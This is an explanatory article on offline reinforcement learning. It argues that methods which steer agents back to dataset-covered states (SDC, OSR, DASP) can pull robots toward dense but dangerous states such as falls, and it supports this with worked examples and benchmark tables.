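# Why returning to dataset support is not the same as returning to safe states

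## What does it mean to return to dataset support, and why do it?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. At each time step, the agent is in a state s, which describes its situation, such as the joint angles and speeds of a robot. It takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a next state s′. Its policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The environment's dynamics, P(s′|s, a), determine the next state and may be random.

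One reward is a poor guide to whether a state is a good place to be, because the consequences of an action often arrive much later. RL therefore works with value, the expected sum of future rewards from a state under a given policy, with later rewards discounted:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a now and then follows the policy. Many algorithms alternate between estimating Q and shifting the policy toward actions with higher Q.

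Ordinary RL learns by trial and error, which is unsafe for tasks like driving a car or treating a patient. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes offline RL as RL that uses previously collected data and collects no more. The data is a fixed set of logged tuples (s, a, r, s′). The behavior policy is whatever produced the log, which may be one controller, a hundred human drivers, or the entire training history of another agent, including its poor early attempts. Unlike an imitator, the learner may depart from the behavior policy wherever the estimated values favor a different action.

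### The edge of the data

The support of a probability distribution p is the set of points x with p(x) > 0, the definition that *LASER* (2026) uses in its account of offline RL. Let d(s) be the density of states in the log. The dataset support is the set of states with d(s) > 0, and a covered state is one inside that set. An out-of-distribution (OOD) state lies outside it, or in a region where the density is very low.

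The clause about low density matters in practice because a robot with continuous joint angles almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so a finite log contains only isolated points. Researchers have to estimate a density from those points and choose a threshold for what counts as supported. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set a threshold for actions. They count an action as supported in a state only if its share of the logged actions there exceeds a small value ε, and a state absent from the log has no supported actions. Density in this sense measures only how often the behavior policy visited a state, not how those visits went.

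The policy is untrained outside the support. Training adjusts Q and π at states drawn from the log, and Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dealing with the Unknown* that the standard update never evaluates or changes Q at a state missing from the log. A neural network still outputs an action there, because it outputs something for every input. That action may be sensible near the data, where the network can generalize from neighboring states, but training does not constrain it farther out.

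Returning to dataset support matters only because an agent can leave it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, identifies the field's central mismatch as the difference between the distribution of the log, which follows the behavior policy, and the distribution the learned policy generates when it runs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the OOD state issue as the existence of a state that the learned policy reaches with positive density in the test environment and for which d(s) = 0. The paper lists several ways a policy can reach such a state.

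An agent can leave the dataset's support when its learned policy takes an action that the log does not contain, or when it starts in a new state. *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot used as a standard benchmark. Its starting state has 17 dimensions, each drawn from the range −0.1 to 0.1, and a log of a million samples contains only about a thousand starting states, which cover that space very thinly. If the dynamics are random, the log may contain only some of an action's possible outcomes. In the physical world, the robot can also be pushed into a new state by a gust of wind or a person who bumps into it.

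Small departures from the dataset tend to grow. In an unfamiliar state, the policy picks a more or less arbitrary action, which leads to an even less familiar state, where there is less data to support the next choice. Ni and colleagues compare this to compounding errors in imitation learning and consider it still a practical bottleneck.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) give direct evidence for the bottleneck in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They trained agents offline on six benchmark tasks, continued training with live interaction, and tracked how far each policy's actions were from an expert's. This distance often stayed flat on states from the dataset, but it shrank on the states the policy itself visited, and performance improved as it shrank. The distance is a proxy, since a policy can differ from the expert and still do well, but the pattern suggests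 that the agents had already learned about as much as they could on states the dataset covered and were losing performance on other states.

Most offline RL methods do little about this because they constrain actions. BEAR, for example, keeps the learned policy's actions close to those of the behavior policy, and conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated values of actions that the log does not support. Both make the agent less likely to leave the data, but once it has left, there are no logged actions for the policy to stay close to. Li and colleagues responded by lowering the estimated value of unseen states and raising that of covered ones, so that a policy trained to maximize value tends to move back toward the data. State correction is more direct because it trains the policy to return from OOD states to covered ones.

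### How State Deviation Correction works

Zhang and colleagues' State Deviation Correction (SDC) was the first full method of this kind. It fits two models to the log. The dynamics model M models the environment by predicting the next state from a state and an action. The transition model U models where the behavior policy tended to go. It takes only a state and generates a next state like those that followed it in the log, whatever the action was.

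The correction then proceeds as follows.

1. Take a logged state s and add a little noise: ŝ = s + β·ε, where ε comes from a standard Gaussian distribution and β is a small constant. The noisy state ŝ stands in for an OOD state.
2. Ask the current policy for an action â at ŝ.
3. Feed ŝ and â to M, which predicts where the agent would land: ŝ′.
4. Feed the original, noise-free s to U, which generates a next state s̄′ typical of the log.
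5. Measure the distance between the two predicted landing places, and adjust the policy to reduce it.

For the distance, Zhang and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a way to compare two distributions through samples. It relies on a kernel k(x, y), a similarity score that is high for points close together and falls toward zero as they move apart. With samples x from M and samples y from U,

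MMD² = mean k(x, x′) − 2 · mean k(x, y) + mean k(y, y′)

The outer terms measure how tightly each set of samples clusters, and the middle term measures how close the two sets are to each other. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel, up to sampling error. SDC draws only four samples from each model.

The full training problem for the policy is

maximize E[Q(s, a)], with a drawn from π(·|s),

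subject to E[MMD(M(ŝ, π(·|ŝ)), U(·|s))] ≤ η

The top line is the usual goal of RL, to prefer actions with high estimated value. The constraint is the return requirement: on average, the place where the policy takes the agent from a noisy state must lie within η of the place where the log went from the clean one. Zhang and colleagues set η to 0.05. In practice they fold the constraint into a single loss,

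L(π) = −E[Q(s, a)] + α · (E[MMD(M(ŝ, π(·|ŝ)), U(·|s))] − η)

During training, the multiplier α rises when the policy breaks the constraint and falls when the policy satisfies it by a margin. Both models stay frozen during this step, so only changes to the policy can lower the loss. The Q-values come from CQL, so SDC adds state correction to a method that already constrains actions.

The value term uses only logged states s, so the only training signal at the noisy states is the MMD term, which contains no reward and no marker of danger. The policy therefore learns to go where the log went next, whether or not that was a good place to go. The correction also has a short range, because it looks only one step ahead, where the dynamics model is most accurate, and starts from states with a limited amount of noise. When Zhang and colleagues made β too large, performance fell because the target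 was too far from the noisy next state to be a useful guide, and when they made it too small, the policy never trained on unfamiliar states and failed the task. Setting η too large had a similar effect, since it left the constraint too loose to bind.

Their clearest demonstration is a small navigation task on a square map that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. The state is the agent's position and the action is its velocity. An obstacle stands in the way. Each time step brings a penalty of 0.1, and reaching the goal area brings a reward of 100 and ends the episode. The log holds the experience of another agent that trained on this map until it mastered it, and every trajectory in the log starts at y ≤ 0.8. At test time the agent starts between y = 0.8 and y = 0.9, just above anything in the data.

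Zhang and colleagues ran SDC, BEAR and CQL five times each, and SDC performed best by a large margin. BEAR and CQL kept acting as the behavior policy would have, as if they were still on a logged route, and failed the task from a start only slightly out of place. Plots of the visited positions show the SDC agent back inside the region that the log covers, while the BEAR and CQL agents strayed from it.

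Going back was the right move because the log came from an agent that had learned to reach the goal. The covered region therefore contained complete routes around the obstacle, and the Q-values along those routes favored actions that led to the goal. Once the agent was back on one of these routes, it only had to follow it. The map also had no traps. The obstacle blocks the agent without damaging it, and a wasted step reduces the reward by 0.1, compared with a bonus of 100, so the goal was still within reach even if the agent returned to a mediocre logged position. Both facts are specific to this log and this map, and SDC did not have to check either of them.

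The method also does well on larger problems, though less consistently. On HalfCheetah, with a log of 90% random and 10% expert behavior, SDC scored 70.2 and CQL 34.7, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. On a simulated two-legged walker with 60% random data, CQL scored 81.5 and SDC 65.9. *RAD* (2025) reports a harsher version of the navigation test, which removes from the log every trajectory that enters one region and then starts the agent in that region. Its method, which retrieves target states from the log and steers toward them, performed better than the baselines. All of these scores measure reward, not how often accidents occur.

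Later work kept the basic idea but changed how it is implemented. For instance, a method called OSR learns which action would connect a noisy state to a logged next state. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that "mechanically returning to in-distribution states may not be optimal behavior", and Mao and colleagues built a correction method that favors covered states with high estimated value. These objections concern lost reward, while safety is a separate issue that needs its own definitions.

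### Failure, dead-end and safe states

If the navigation map includes a cliff, knowing that a position appears in the log is no longer enough to tell whether it is safe. A failure state is one that the agent must never enter, such as a robot lying on the ground or a car having hit something. Engineers can usually specify these states in advance.

The harder cases are the states just before a failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) describes a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop in time, even if it brakes at once. This is a dead-end state, meaning that failure has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided. The paper calls such states "irrecoverable". The term "dead-end" appears in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021),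 where it means a patient's condition from which a bad outcome follows with probability one, whatever the doctors do.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides the state space along these lines into failure states, dead-end states and safe states, which are all the rest. A state is therefore safe if some available policy can avoid failure from then on. That policy need not be the one in use. For example, a car a hundred meters from a wall is in a safe state if its brakes work, even when its current policy is about to accelerate.

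In a random environment nobody can promise that failure will never come, so the definition needs a probability. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, require that some policy π satisfy

P(no failure during the next T steps, starting from s and following π) ≥ 1 − δ

for a chosen horizon T and a small tolerance δ. They call a state that passes this test "viable" and reserve "safe" for any state that is not yet a failure, so that in their vocabulary a robot in the middle of an unrecoverable stumble is still safe. They warn that the literature uses the word both ways, which is worth remembering when a paper advertises a return to safe states. The probabilistic test also opens a gap between safe and dead-end. If the best possible policy avoids failure 60 percent of the time and δ is 0.05, the state is not safe, yet it is not a dead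 end in the strict medical sense either.

A state is covered if d(s) > 0, which depends only on the log. It is safe if a good enough policy exists from there, which depends on the dynamics and the available actions, not on the log. Deleting a week of trips from a driving log leaves some states uncovered but doesn't change how safe they are. If the road freezes, some states become less safe, but their coverage stays the same. A covered state can therefore be unsafe. For example, a log that contains a collision also contains the state half a second earlier, when no policy could have avoided it. An uncovered state can also be safe, such as a car parked on a quiet street that no logged trip used.

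## How can a state be well covered by the data and still be dangerous?

Most large logs contain some bad outcomes, such as a robot dropping its load, a patient dying, or a driver clipping a cone. The states recorded at those moments have d(s) > 0, so they pass a test for coverage.

### Failures and the moments before them

Even "expert" data contains failures. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) provides logs from three-fingered robots that push or lift a cube. Its expert controllers succeeded in at least 80 percent of pushes and 60 percent of lifts on every robot. The failures were of skill, since a misplaced cube harms nobody, but they show that an "expert" label doesn't make every logged state a good one.

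Researchers deliberately include unsafe behavior in logs for safety research. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected over 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks, such as steering around obstacles, running under a speed limit and driving. Each record includes a cost, a signal separate from reward that marks violations. The controllers that produced the data had trained under a range of cost limits, so the data contains both careful and reckless behavior. The team also thinned out trajectories with similar total reward and cost, so density in the published log partly reflects their editing.

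They then trained policies to imitate the entire log. These policies averaged about three times the allowed cost on two groups of tasks and twice on the driving tasks, where they exceeded the limit in all nine. Some of this cost might come from poor copying, since imitators can drift out of the data. But policies that imitated only the low-cost trajectories averaged below the limit in all three groups, which suggests that most of the excess came from the behavior in the log. The cost varies by task. In *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026), policies that imitated full logs from the same collection had a cost of 175 per episode on a simulated four-legged runner, against a budget of 20, but only 10 on a two-legged walker.

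Cost labels make failures easy to find, but they can miss dead-end states. Suppose a car travels at 20 meters per second toward a wall and can brake at 8 meters per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 meters to stop. If the driver never brakes and a log records the car's state every tenth of a second, the log will contain about twelve records in which the car can no longer avoid the wall, followed by one of the collision. A cost signal that marks only collisions is zero for all twelve records before the crash.

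Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way to uncover such states by working backward. Start with K₀, the set of states that are not themselves violations. Then remove every state from which no action is certain to lead back into the set, and repeat:

Kₖ₊₁ = Kₖ ∩ {s : some action a gives P(s′ ∈ Kₖ | s, a) = 1}

For the car, the first pass removes the positions one step from an unavoidable crash, the next pass removes those two steps away, and so on until the full stopping distance is gone. Under mild technical conditions, the states that remain after every pass are exactly those from which the agent can avoid violations forever. Wang and Zhang call this set the viability kernel. The tenth pass can remove a state even if the data contains thousands of visits to it and none of them incurred a cost.

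Fatemi and colleagues studied intensive care records from 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. They trained networks to estimate the chance of a bad outcome even under the best available treatment, and raised a red flag when the estimates crossed a threshold. Among the test patients who died, 5 percent had a red flag throughout their last 24 hours on record, and 13.9 percent throughout their last 8 hours. Because the data has one state for every four hours of care, each patient in the 24-hour group adds about six consecutive states from which recovery was probably impossible.

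The flags are estimates, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading them as proven dead ends. The log can't be used to tell whether a treatment that nobody tried could have saved a patient. Still, the flags separate patients who died from survivors well. Of those who died, 32.6 percent had a red flag that lasted more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 percent of survivors. Deaths are also common in the newer database used in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where 836 of 6,188 sepsis patients died.

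### Near misses

A near miss can be more misleading than a failure because the log records it as a good result. Suppose a car that takes a bend at a certain speed slides off the road one time in ten. If the log has five passes at that speed, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that all five went well, leaving no sign of the danger in the data.

A good outcome is weaker evidence of safety when the environment is more random. Wang and Zhang treat a recorded stretch without violations as evidence that its first state was safe for at least that long. In a deterministic environment this is proof, because repeating the same actions from that state gives the same result. One safe pass through the slippery bend is not proof, because the same actions could lead to a crash another time.

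Near misses show up in results only if researchers measure them. In *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026), one operator used a joystick to steer a mobile robot past two obstacles 114 times. Ten runs were fast and possibly unsafe, ten were slow and careful, and the other 94 had no label. The researchers trained several policies on this log and measured how often each came too close to an obstacle, as well as whether it reached the goal without a collision. One policy succeeded in eight of ten trials but spent 4.89 percent of its time steps within the unsafe distance, and counting only collisions would have missed most of those steps.

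Liu and colleagues took up to 10 percent of the high-cost trajectories and changed their totals to show high reward and acceptable cost, as if reckless behavior had happened to turn out well. They then tested CPQ, an offline method that estimates future cost to screen out unsafe actions. On one group of tasks, it performed much worse with the altered data, earning less reward and incurring more cost. The edit did not change the logged states and actions, so any measure of coverage would have been the same before and after.

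### How a fallen robot fills a log

So far, the dangerous states have been a minority of the log, but they can also be its densest part. This is because density depends on how many time steps the log contains near a state, and a robot that falls may spend a long time on the ground.

Suppose a log holds 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and in 20 of them the robot falls at step 200 and can't get up. Each fall adds 800 records of the robot on the floor, so these make up 16,000 of the 100,000 records, or 16 percent. If the simulator instead stops each episode at the fall, only 20 of about 84,000 records show the robot on the floor, or 0.02 percent. The density of this state differs by a factor of nearly 700 between the two logs, even though the robot falls equally often and being on the floor is equally bad in both.

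Stopping at the fall is called early termination, and researchers who simulate bodies use it partly for this reason. *DeepMimic* (2018), a paper on training simulated characters to walk and do flips, ends an episode when the torso or head touches the ground. Without this rule, according to the paper, characters struggling "in vain" on the ground would dominate the data from early in training. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) similarly resets simulated animals when they stray too far from a recorded movement, to keep unrecoverable states out of the training data. Both papers use live simulation, but saving the whole history of such a run without the rule would produce a log full of fallen bodies. Offline RL often uses saved training histories like this, as SDC's navigation test did.

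Early termination keeps the many failure states after a fall out of the log, but the log still contains the stumble before it, including dead ends from which the robot can no longer avoid falling. It also makes the end of an episode ambiguous, because an episode may end when the robot falls or when a robot that is walking well reaches the time limit. Wang and Zhang therefore record physical failures and time limits separately, and count only physical failures as violations.

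### When the agent or the world is different

A state may be safe only under a policy that the returning agent lacks. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on avoiding dead ends, describe a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads and an expert who can bring the car back in time. If experts produced the data, it may contain many examples of driving on narrow roads and no accidents there. A new policy that steers slightly worse can return to the same road and crash.

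The new policy may also lack information that the original driver had. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (2025) shows how this distorts safety statistics. Let W be something the behavior policy π_b could sense but the log doesn't record. Among logged cases where the driver took action a, the share that stayed safe is

P_log(safe | a) = E_W[P(safe | a, W) · π_b(a | W)] / E_W[π_b(a | W)]

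A controller that takes action a without regard to W will instead get

P_new(safe | a) = E_W[P(safe | a, W)]

An action's success rate in the log can differ from its success rate under the controller because the log gives more weight to the conditions in which the driver chose that action. Suppose a bend is icy on 30 percent of days, and taking it fast is always safe on a dry road but safe only half the time on ice. A driver who can feel the ice goes fast only when the road is dry, so every fast pass in the log is safe. A controller that can't detect ice and always goes fast stays on the road with probability 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. It crashes on 15 percent of passes, even though the log contains no crashes at that bend and speed. More data from the same driver would not reveal the problem.

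The world can also change after the log ends. Suppose a delivery robot crossed a courtyard every day for a year, and workers then dug a trench across its path. If the state is only the robot's position, the data still covers the path well. If the state includes a camera image, the trench makes the scene look new, and a test for OOD states might catch it. A coverage test can detect such a change only if the state description includes what changed.

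### Safe ground outside the log

The opposite error is to treat an unfamiliar state as dangerous. If someone pushes a robot into an empty side room that the log doesn't cover, going back to a logged stairway would only increase the risk.

But the log can't show that the side room is safe. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025) explains why such states are hard to label. If a state is missing from the log, the states one step away from it are probably missing too, so a learned safety score for them may be wrong. The paper therefore labels an unlabeled state as safe only if some action leads to a next state that is "seen & safe". The safety score is more trustworthy when the next state is familiar, but the score still has to be good. As a result, a safe state far from the logged states may never be labeled safe.

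The path back to the data can also be dangerous. In the navigation test of Zhang and colleagues, an obstacle stood between the agent and the logged routes. If that obstacle had been an open stairwell, an agent taking the shortest way back to those routes would have fallen into it.

Data density alone does not show whether a state is dangerous. *Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a recovery policy for a robot arm that moves in whatever direction the estimated density of the training data rises fastest. On a floor with a stairwell, careful operators would leave a gap in the data around the hole. They might also leave a similar gap in a harmless corner that nobody needed to visit. A smooth density estimate rises toward the data on the far side of either gap, so a policy that follows it would treat the two gaps alike.

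### The corridor, the edge and the floor

A small example shows how these differences affect the choice of where to return. Suppose a robot is walking along a raised corridor when someone bumps it into a state x that is not in the log but is close to a logged state s. The log contains 100 next states for s. The robot is in the corridor in 30 of them, at its edge in 10, and on the floor in 60, having fallen there for good. The three places account for the same shares of visits across the whole log. From x, the robot can reach any of them in one step.

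The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins upright and 0 for each step on the floor, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the corridor, it follows a policy that keeps it there. From the edge, whatever it does, it moves to the corridor or falls to the floor with probability one half each. The values are then

V(corridor) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

V(edge) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 5.5

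V(floor) = 0

| Place | Share of the log | Log density | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.30 | −1.20 | 10 | safe |
| Edge | 0.10 | −2.30 | 5.5 | neither safe nor a dead end |
| Floor | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0 | failure |

The edge is unsafe because the robot falls half the time even under the best policy, but it is not a dead end because the robot can still escape. Although nobody logged the spot x, it is safe because one of its actions leads to the corridor.

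A robot that checks only for dataset support has no reason to prefer any of the three places over another, since all of them have a density above zero. A stricter threshold makes matters worse. If the robot accepts only places with a density above 0.2, it rules out the edge but keeps the floor. If it requires more than 0.5, only the floor is left.

A robot that maximizes log density also goes to the floor, since the floor's log density, −0.51, is the highest of the three. Reichlin and colleagues' policy moves toward higher density in small steps, so in a larger space it might stop at a nearer peak, but here every place is one step away.

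SDC's return constraint compares where the policy lands from x with where the log went from s. If the corridor, the edge and the floor are far apart, the kernel is 1 for two samples from the same place and 0 otherwise, so the squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the policy's and the log's shares of landings in each place. It is zero when the policy matches the log by going to the corridor 30 percent of the time, the edge 10 percent and the floor 60 percent. A robot that does this falls immediately in 60 percent of cases, and in another 5 percent after a stop at the edge. The average value of the place where it lands is 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 3.55, when it could have had 10 by always going to the corridor.

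A policy that always picks the same place does no better by this measure. Its squared MMD is 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.26 if it always goes to the floor, 0.7² + 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.86 if it always goes to the corridor, and 1.26 if it always goes to the edge. The corridor, the safest choice, therefore has more than three times the squared MMD of the floor, the worst choice.

These results isolate the pull toward the log. Real algorithms usually add a reward-maximizing term, which can outweigh this pull. SDC's reward term acts only at logged states such as s, but because x is close to s and the same network outputs the actions at both, a strong preference for the corridor at s can carry over to x. SDC also limits only the average mismatch, so it can allow a large mismatch at x if the policy matches the log well elsewhere. If the average is too high, though, training pushes the policy back toward the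 mixture of places in the log, including the floor.

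## Do published recovery methods treat covered states as safe?

At least two papers do so in their wording. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe recovering into "in-sample(safe) states". Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a return to "in-distribution (safe) regions". The bracketed word may only be shorthand, so the quantity that each method trains its policy to increase is better evidence.

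Both teams have a kind of safety in mind, since a policy's actions are less arbitrary where the log is dense. This kind of safety depends on how well the policy has learned a state, not on whether failure is avoidable from there. A state with many training examples can itself be a failure, such as lying on the floor.

### OSR: which action leads to a logged state?

SDC has to predict where an action will lead from an unfamiliar state, which is difficult when states have many dimensions. Out-of-sample State Recovery (OSR), the 2023 method, avoids this with an inverse dynamics model, which takes a state and a next state and predicts the action that connects them. By Bayes' theorem,

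I(a|s, s′) = π_b(a|s) · P(s′|s, a) / P(s′|s, π_b)

π_b is the behavior policy, and the denominator is the probability of reaching s′ from s under that policy. An action gets a high probability if the behavior policy often chose it in s and it often leads to s′.

To prepare the model for OOD states, Jiang and colleagues copy each logged step and add noise to the state s, as SDC does, but leave the action and the next state s′ unchanged. The model then learns to predict the action that leads from the noisy state ŝ to s′. It is trained to predict the logged action, which led to s′ from s, but nothing in the log confirms that the same action works from ŝ. The noise therefore has to be tiny. On one log for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, raising the noise scale from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the score from 112.9 to 17.1.

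OSR trains the policy toward this model with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a))

It is zero when the two are equal, and it becomes large when q gives little probability to something that p does often. OSR's recovery term is

minimize E[KL(E[I(a|s̃, s′)] ‖ π(a|s̃))]

where s̃ is a clean or noisy state and the inner average runs over the next states s′ that the behavior policy reaches from the clean one. The log's side stands in the place of p, so the term penalizes the policy for leaving out anything the behavior policy did regularly.

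At a logged state, the average can be worked out exactly:

Σ P(s′|s, π_b) · π_b(a|s) · P(s′|s, a) / P(s′|s, π_b) = π_b(a|s) · Σ P(s′|s, a) = π_b(a|s)

Both sums run over s′, so the denominator cancels and the target is the behavior policy itself. For noisy states, Jiang and colleagues present a theorem that the term has the same solution as minimizing KL(P(s′|s, π_b) ‖ P(s′|ŝ, π)), which compares the next states under the behavior policy from s with those under the new policy from ŝ. The theorem assumes that the behavior policy's transitions change smoothly from state to state and that the new policy gives every action some probability. They describe the result as a KL version of SDC. In the mathematics, then, a "safe" state is one that tended to come next in the log.

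In the raised corridor example, OSR's target is again 30 percent of visits to the corridor, 10 percent to the edge and 60 percent to the floor. A policy that visits the corridor 98 percent of the time, and the edge and floor 1 percent each, has a KL divergence of 2.33 from this target. If it visits the floor 98 percent of the time instead, the divergence is only 0.96. A policy that never falls has an infinite divergence because it gives no probability to the floor, which appears often in the log.

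The full training loss also rewards high Q-values, and the KL term has a weight of 0.5. Unlike SDC, OSR maximizes Q at both the logged and the noisy states. The Q-function is trained only on logged states, so it has to generalize to the nearby noisy ones.

### OSR-v: familiarity inside the value estimate

A variant called OSR-v drops the KL term and changes the Q-function instead. It adds the following to the usual training of Q:

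minimize α · E[Q(s̃, a_π) − Q(s̃, a_I)]

The action a_π comes from the current policy and a_I from the inverse dynamics model. The term lowers the estimated value of actions the policy currently favors and raises that of actions that lead to the logged next states. Jiang and colleagues show that this is approximately the same as raising the value of the logged next states and lowering the value of those the policy reaches. The term applies in the same way whether the log records a fall or a recovery.

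The reward still enters through the rest of the loss, so the outcome depends on the weight α. At logged states the added term is identical to CQL's penalty, which makes a small calculation possible. If T(a) is the correct Q-value of an action and the policy is held fixed, minimizing the penalty together with the squared error gives

Q(s, a) = T(a) − α · (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)) / (2π_b(a|s))

Suppose the robot in the corridor example has already learned to go to the corridor every time. The correct Q-values are 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for the corridor and 1 for the floor. With α = 1, the estimates become 8.8 and 1.5, so the corridor still looks far better. With α = 6, they become 3 and 4, and falling looks better than staying up. The penalty would change as training continued and the policy changed, but it pushes the policy away from a safe action that appears too rarely in the log. The effect depends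 on the size of α relative to the Q-values. SDC and OSR learn their Q-values with CQL, so they inherit the same bias.

Mao and colleagues object that SDC and OSR pull the agent toward all covered states alike. When Jiang and colleagues removed parts of OSR one at a time, the results also cast doubt on how much of its benchmark performance comes from recovery. On a HalfCheetah log of mixed quality, CQL alone scored 62.4. Adding the inverse dynamics term without noise, so that the policy trained only on logged states, raised the score to 92.3, and the noise added just 2.4 points more. Most of the gain therefore came from training on logged states, where, by the calculation above, the term is a form of imitation.

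### DASP: preferring dense regions

Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP), the 2026 method, gives up on matching where the log went. From a noisy state ŝ, it trains the policy to

maximize E[log d(s′)], with a drawn from π(·|ŝ) and s′ from P(·|ŝ, a)

where d is the density of states in the log. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a way to evaluate the safety of an action by the data density of its consequences. A 2025 preprint of the paper presents it as a "density-based safety requirement" of a kind common in online control. The published version puts the case differently, arguing that a density target is more flexible because the agent can return to any dense region, not to specific states. In the corridor example, the robot no longer has to fall 60 percent of the time to satisfy the objective, but the densest place is still the floor.

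Neither the density nor the dynamics is known, so DASP estimates both with one variational model, meaning a model that replaces an intractable probability with a lower bound it can compute. The model compresses a next state into a short code z. One encoder, q₁(z|s′), produces the code from the next state itself. A second, q₂(z|s, a), has to guess the code from the state and action before the outcome is known. A decoder P(s′|z) turns a code back into a state. The bound on the expected log density is

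E[log P(s′|z)] − KL(q₂(z|s, a) ‖ P(z)) − KL(q₁(z|s′) ‖ q₂(z|s, a))

The first term of the bound is high when the decoder can rebuild the next state from its code. The second penalizes codes that are unusual under a fixed reference distribution P(z), in practice a standard Gaussian. The third is small when the code guessed from the state and action is close to the code of the real next state. After training, the second encoder and the decoder predict the next state, and the bound measures how typical that state is of the log. A fall that appears often in the log is easy to rebuild, so it can score well.

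DASP then clips the score at a threshold τ, because Jiang and colleagues want sufficient density, not the greatest possible density. If the clip acts directly on log density, then with τ = 0.2 the corridor and the floor both score log 0.2 = −1.61, while the edge scores −2.30. With τ = 0.05 all three places score the same. Clipping therefore stops the floor from scoring higher than the corridor, which is an improvement, but the density score still gives the robot no reason to prefer the corridor to the floor.

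The Q-value decides among tied states. DASP maximizes it at logged states alongside the density score, which has a small weight of 0.05 or 0.1, depending on the robot. Even without clipping, the floor's log density exceeds the corridor's by only 0.69, while the correct Q-values differ by 9, so a robot that applied those Q-values at x would choose the floor only if the density weight exceeded 13. At x, however, the policy has to generalize from what it learned at s.

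Jiang and colleagues also tried much larger weights, on logs from a partly trained policy. At a weight of 100, the score dropped from 70.4 to 51.6 on HalfCheetah and from 108.6 to 85.6 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. They attribute such drops to instability. Whatever the cause, favoring dense states more strongly did not make up for putting less emphasis on reward.

### The validity test

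One experiment comes close to testing whether the density score measures safety. For a set of logged states, Jiang and colleagues generated actions from a well-trained policy, which they labeled safe, and random actions, which they labeled unsafe. They predicted each action's next state with both the true simulator and DASP's own model, then converted the density estimates into an average score.

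| Robot | True simulator: "safe" | True simulator: "unsafe" | DASP model: "safe" | DASP model: "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Hopper | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Walker2d | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The gap is consistent, and DASP's predictions reproduce it well. But the labels record only which policy chose each action, and nobody checked whether a random action led to a fall or a trained one led to a dead end. The trained policy came from the medium-expert dataset, half of which is expert behavior, so its actions led to states that were common in the data. Jiang and colleagues first interpret the gap as sensitivity to whether an outcome is in or out of distribution, and only then as an ability to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

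A different dataset could distinguish the two readings. If a random policy had produced the data, random actions would lead to common states and a trained runner's actions to rare ones, so the score would probably favor the random actions, the "unsafe" group. A more direct test would compare an action that leads to a fall common in the data with one that leads to an upright posture absent from it.

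### Does the Q-value make up for this?

All these methods also favor actions with high Q-values, and if a fall ends the rewards, a good Q-function will assign lower values to actions that lead to one. If returning to the logged data outweighed Q-values in practice, performance should collapse once most of that data is bad.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by mixing expert data with data from a randomly initialized policy. Each log had a million samples, of which 50 to 90 percent came from the randomly initialized policy.

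| Robot | Method | 50% random | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | SDC | 88.4 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 88.4 | 70.2 |
| HalfCheetah | CQL | 67.8 | 44.5 | 46.7 | 42.6 | 34.7 |
| Hopper | SDC | 112.8 | 111.6 | 112.0 | 112.3 | 108.5 |
| Hopper | CQL | 111.2 | 111.0 | 110.4 | 110.8 | 102.2 |
| Walker2d | SDC | 88.8 | 65.9 | 85.5 | 49.8 | 26.8 |
| Walker2d | CQL | 88.3 | 81.5 | 48.3 | 50.5 | 17.6 |

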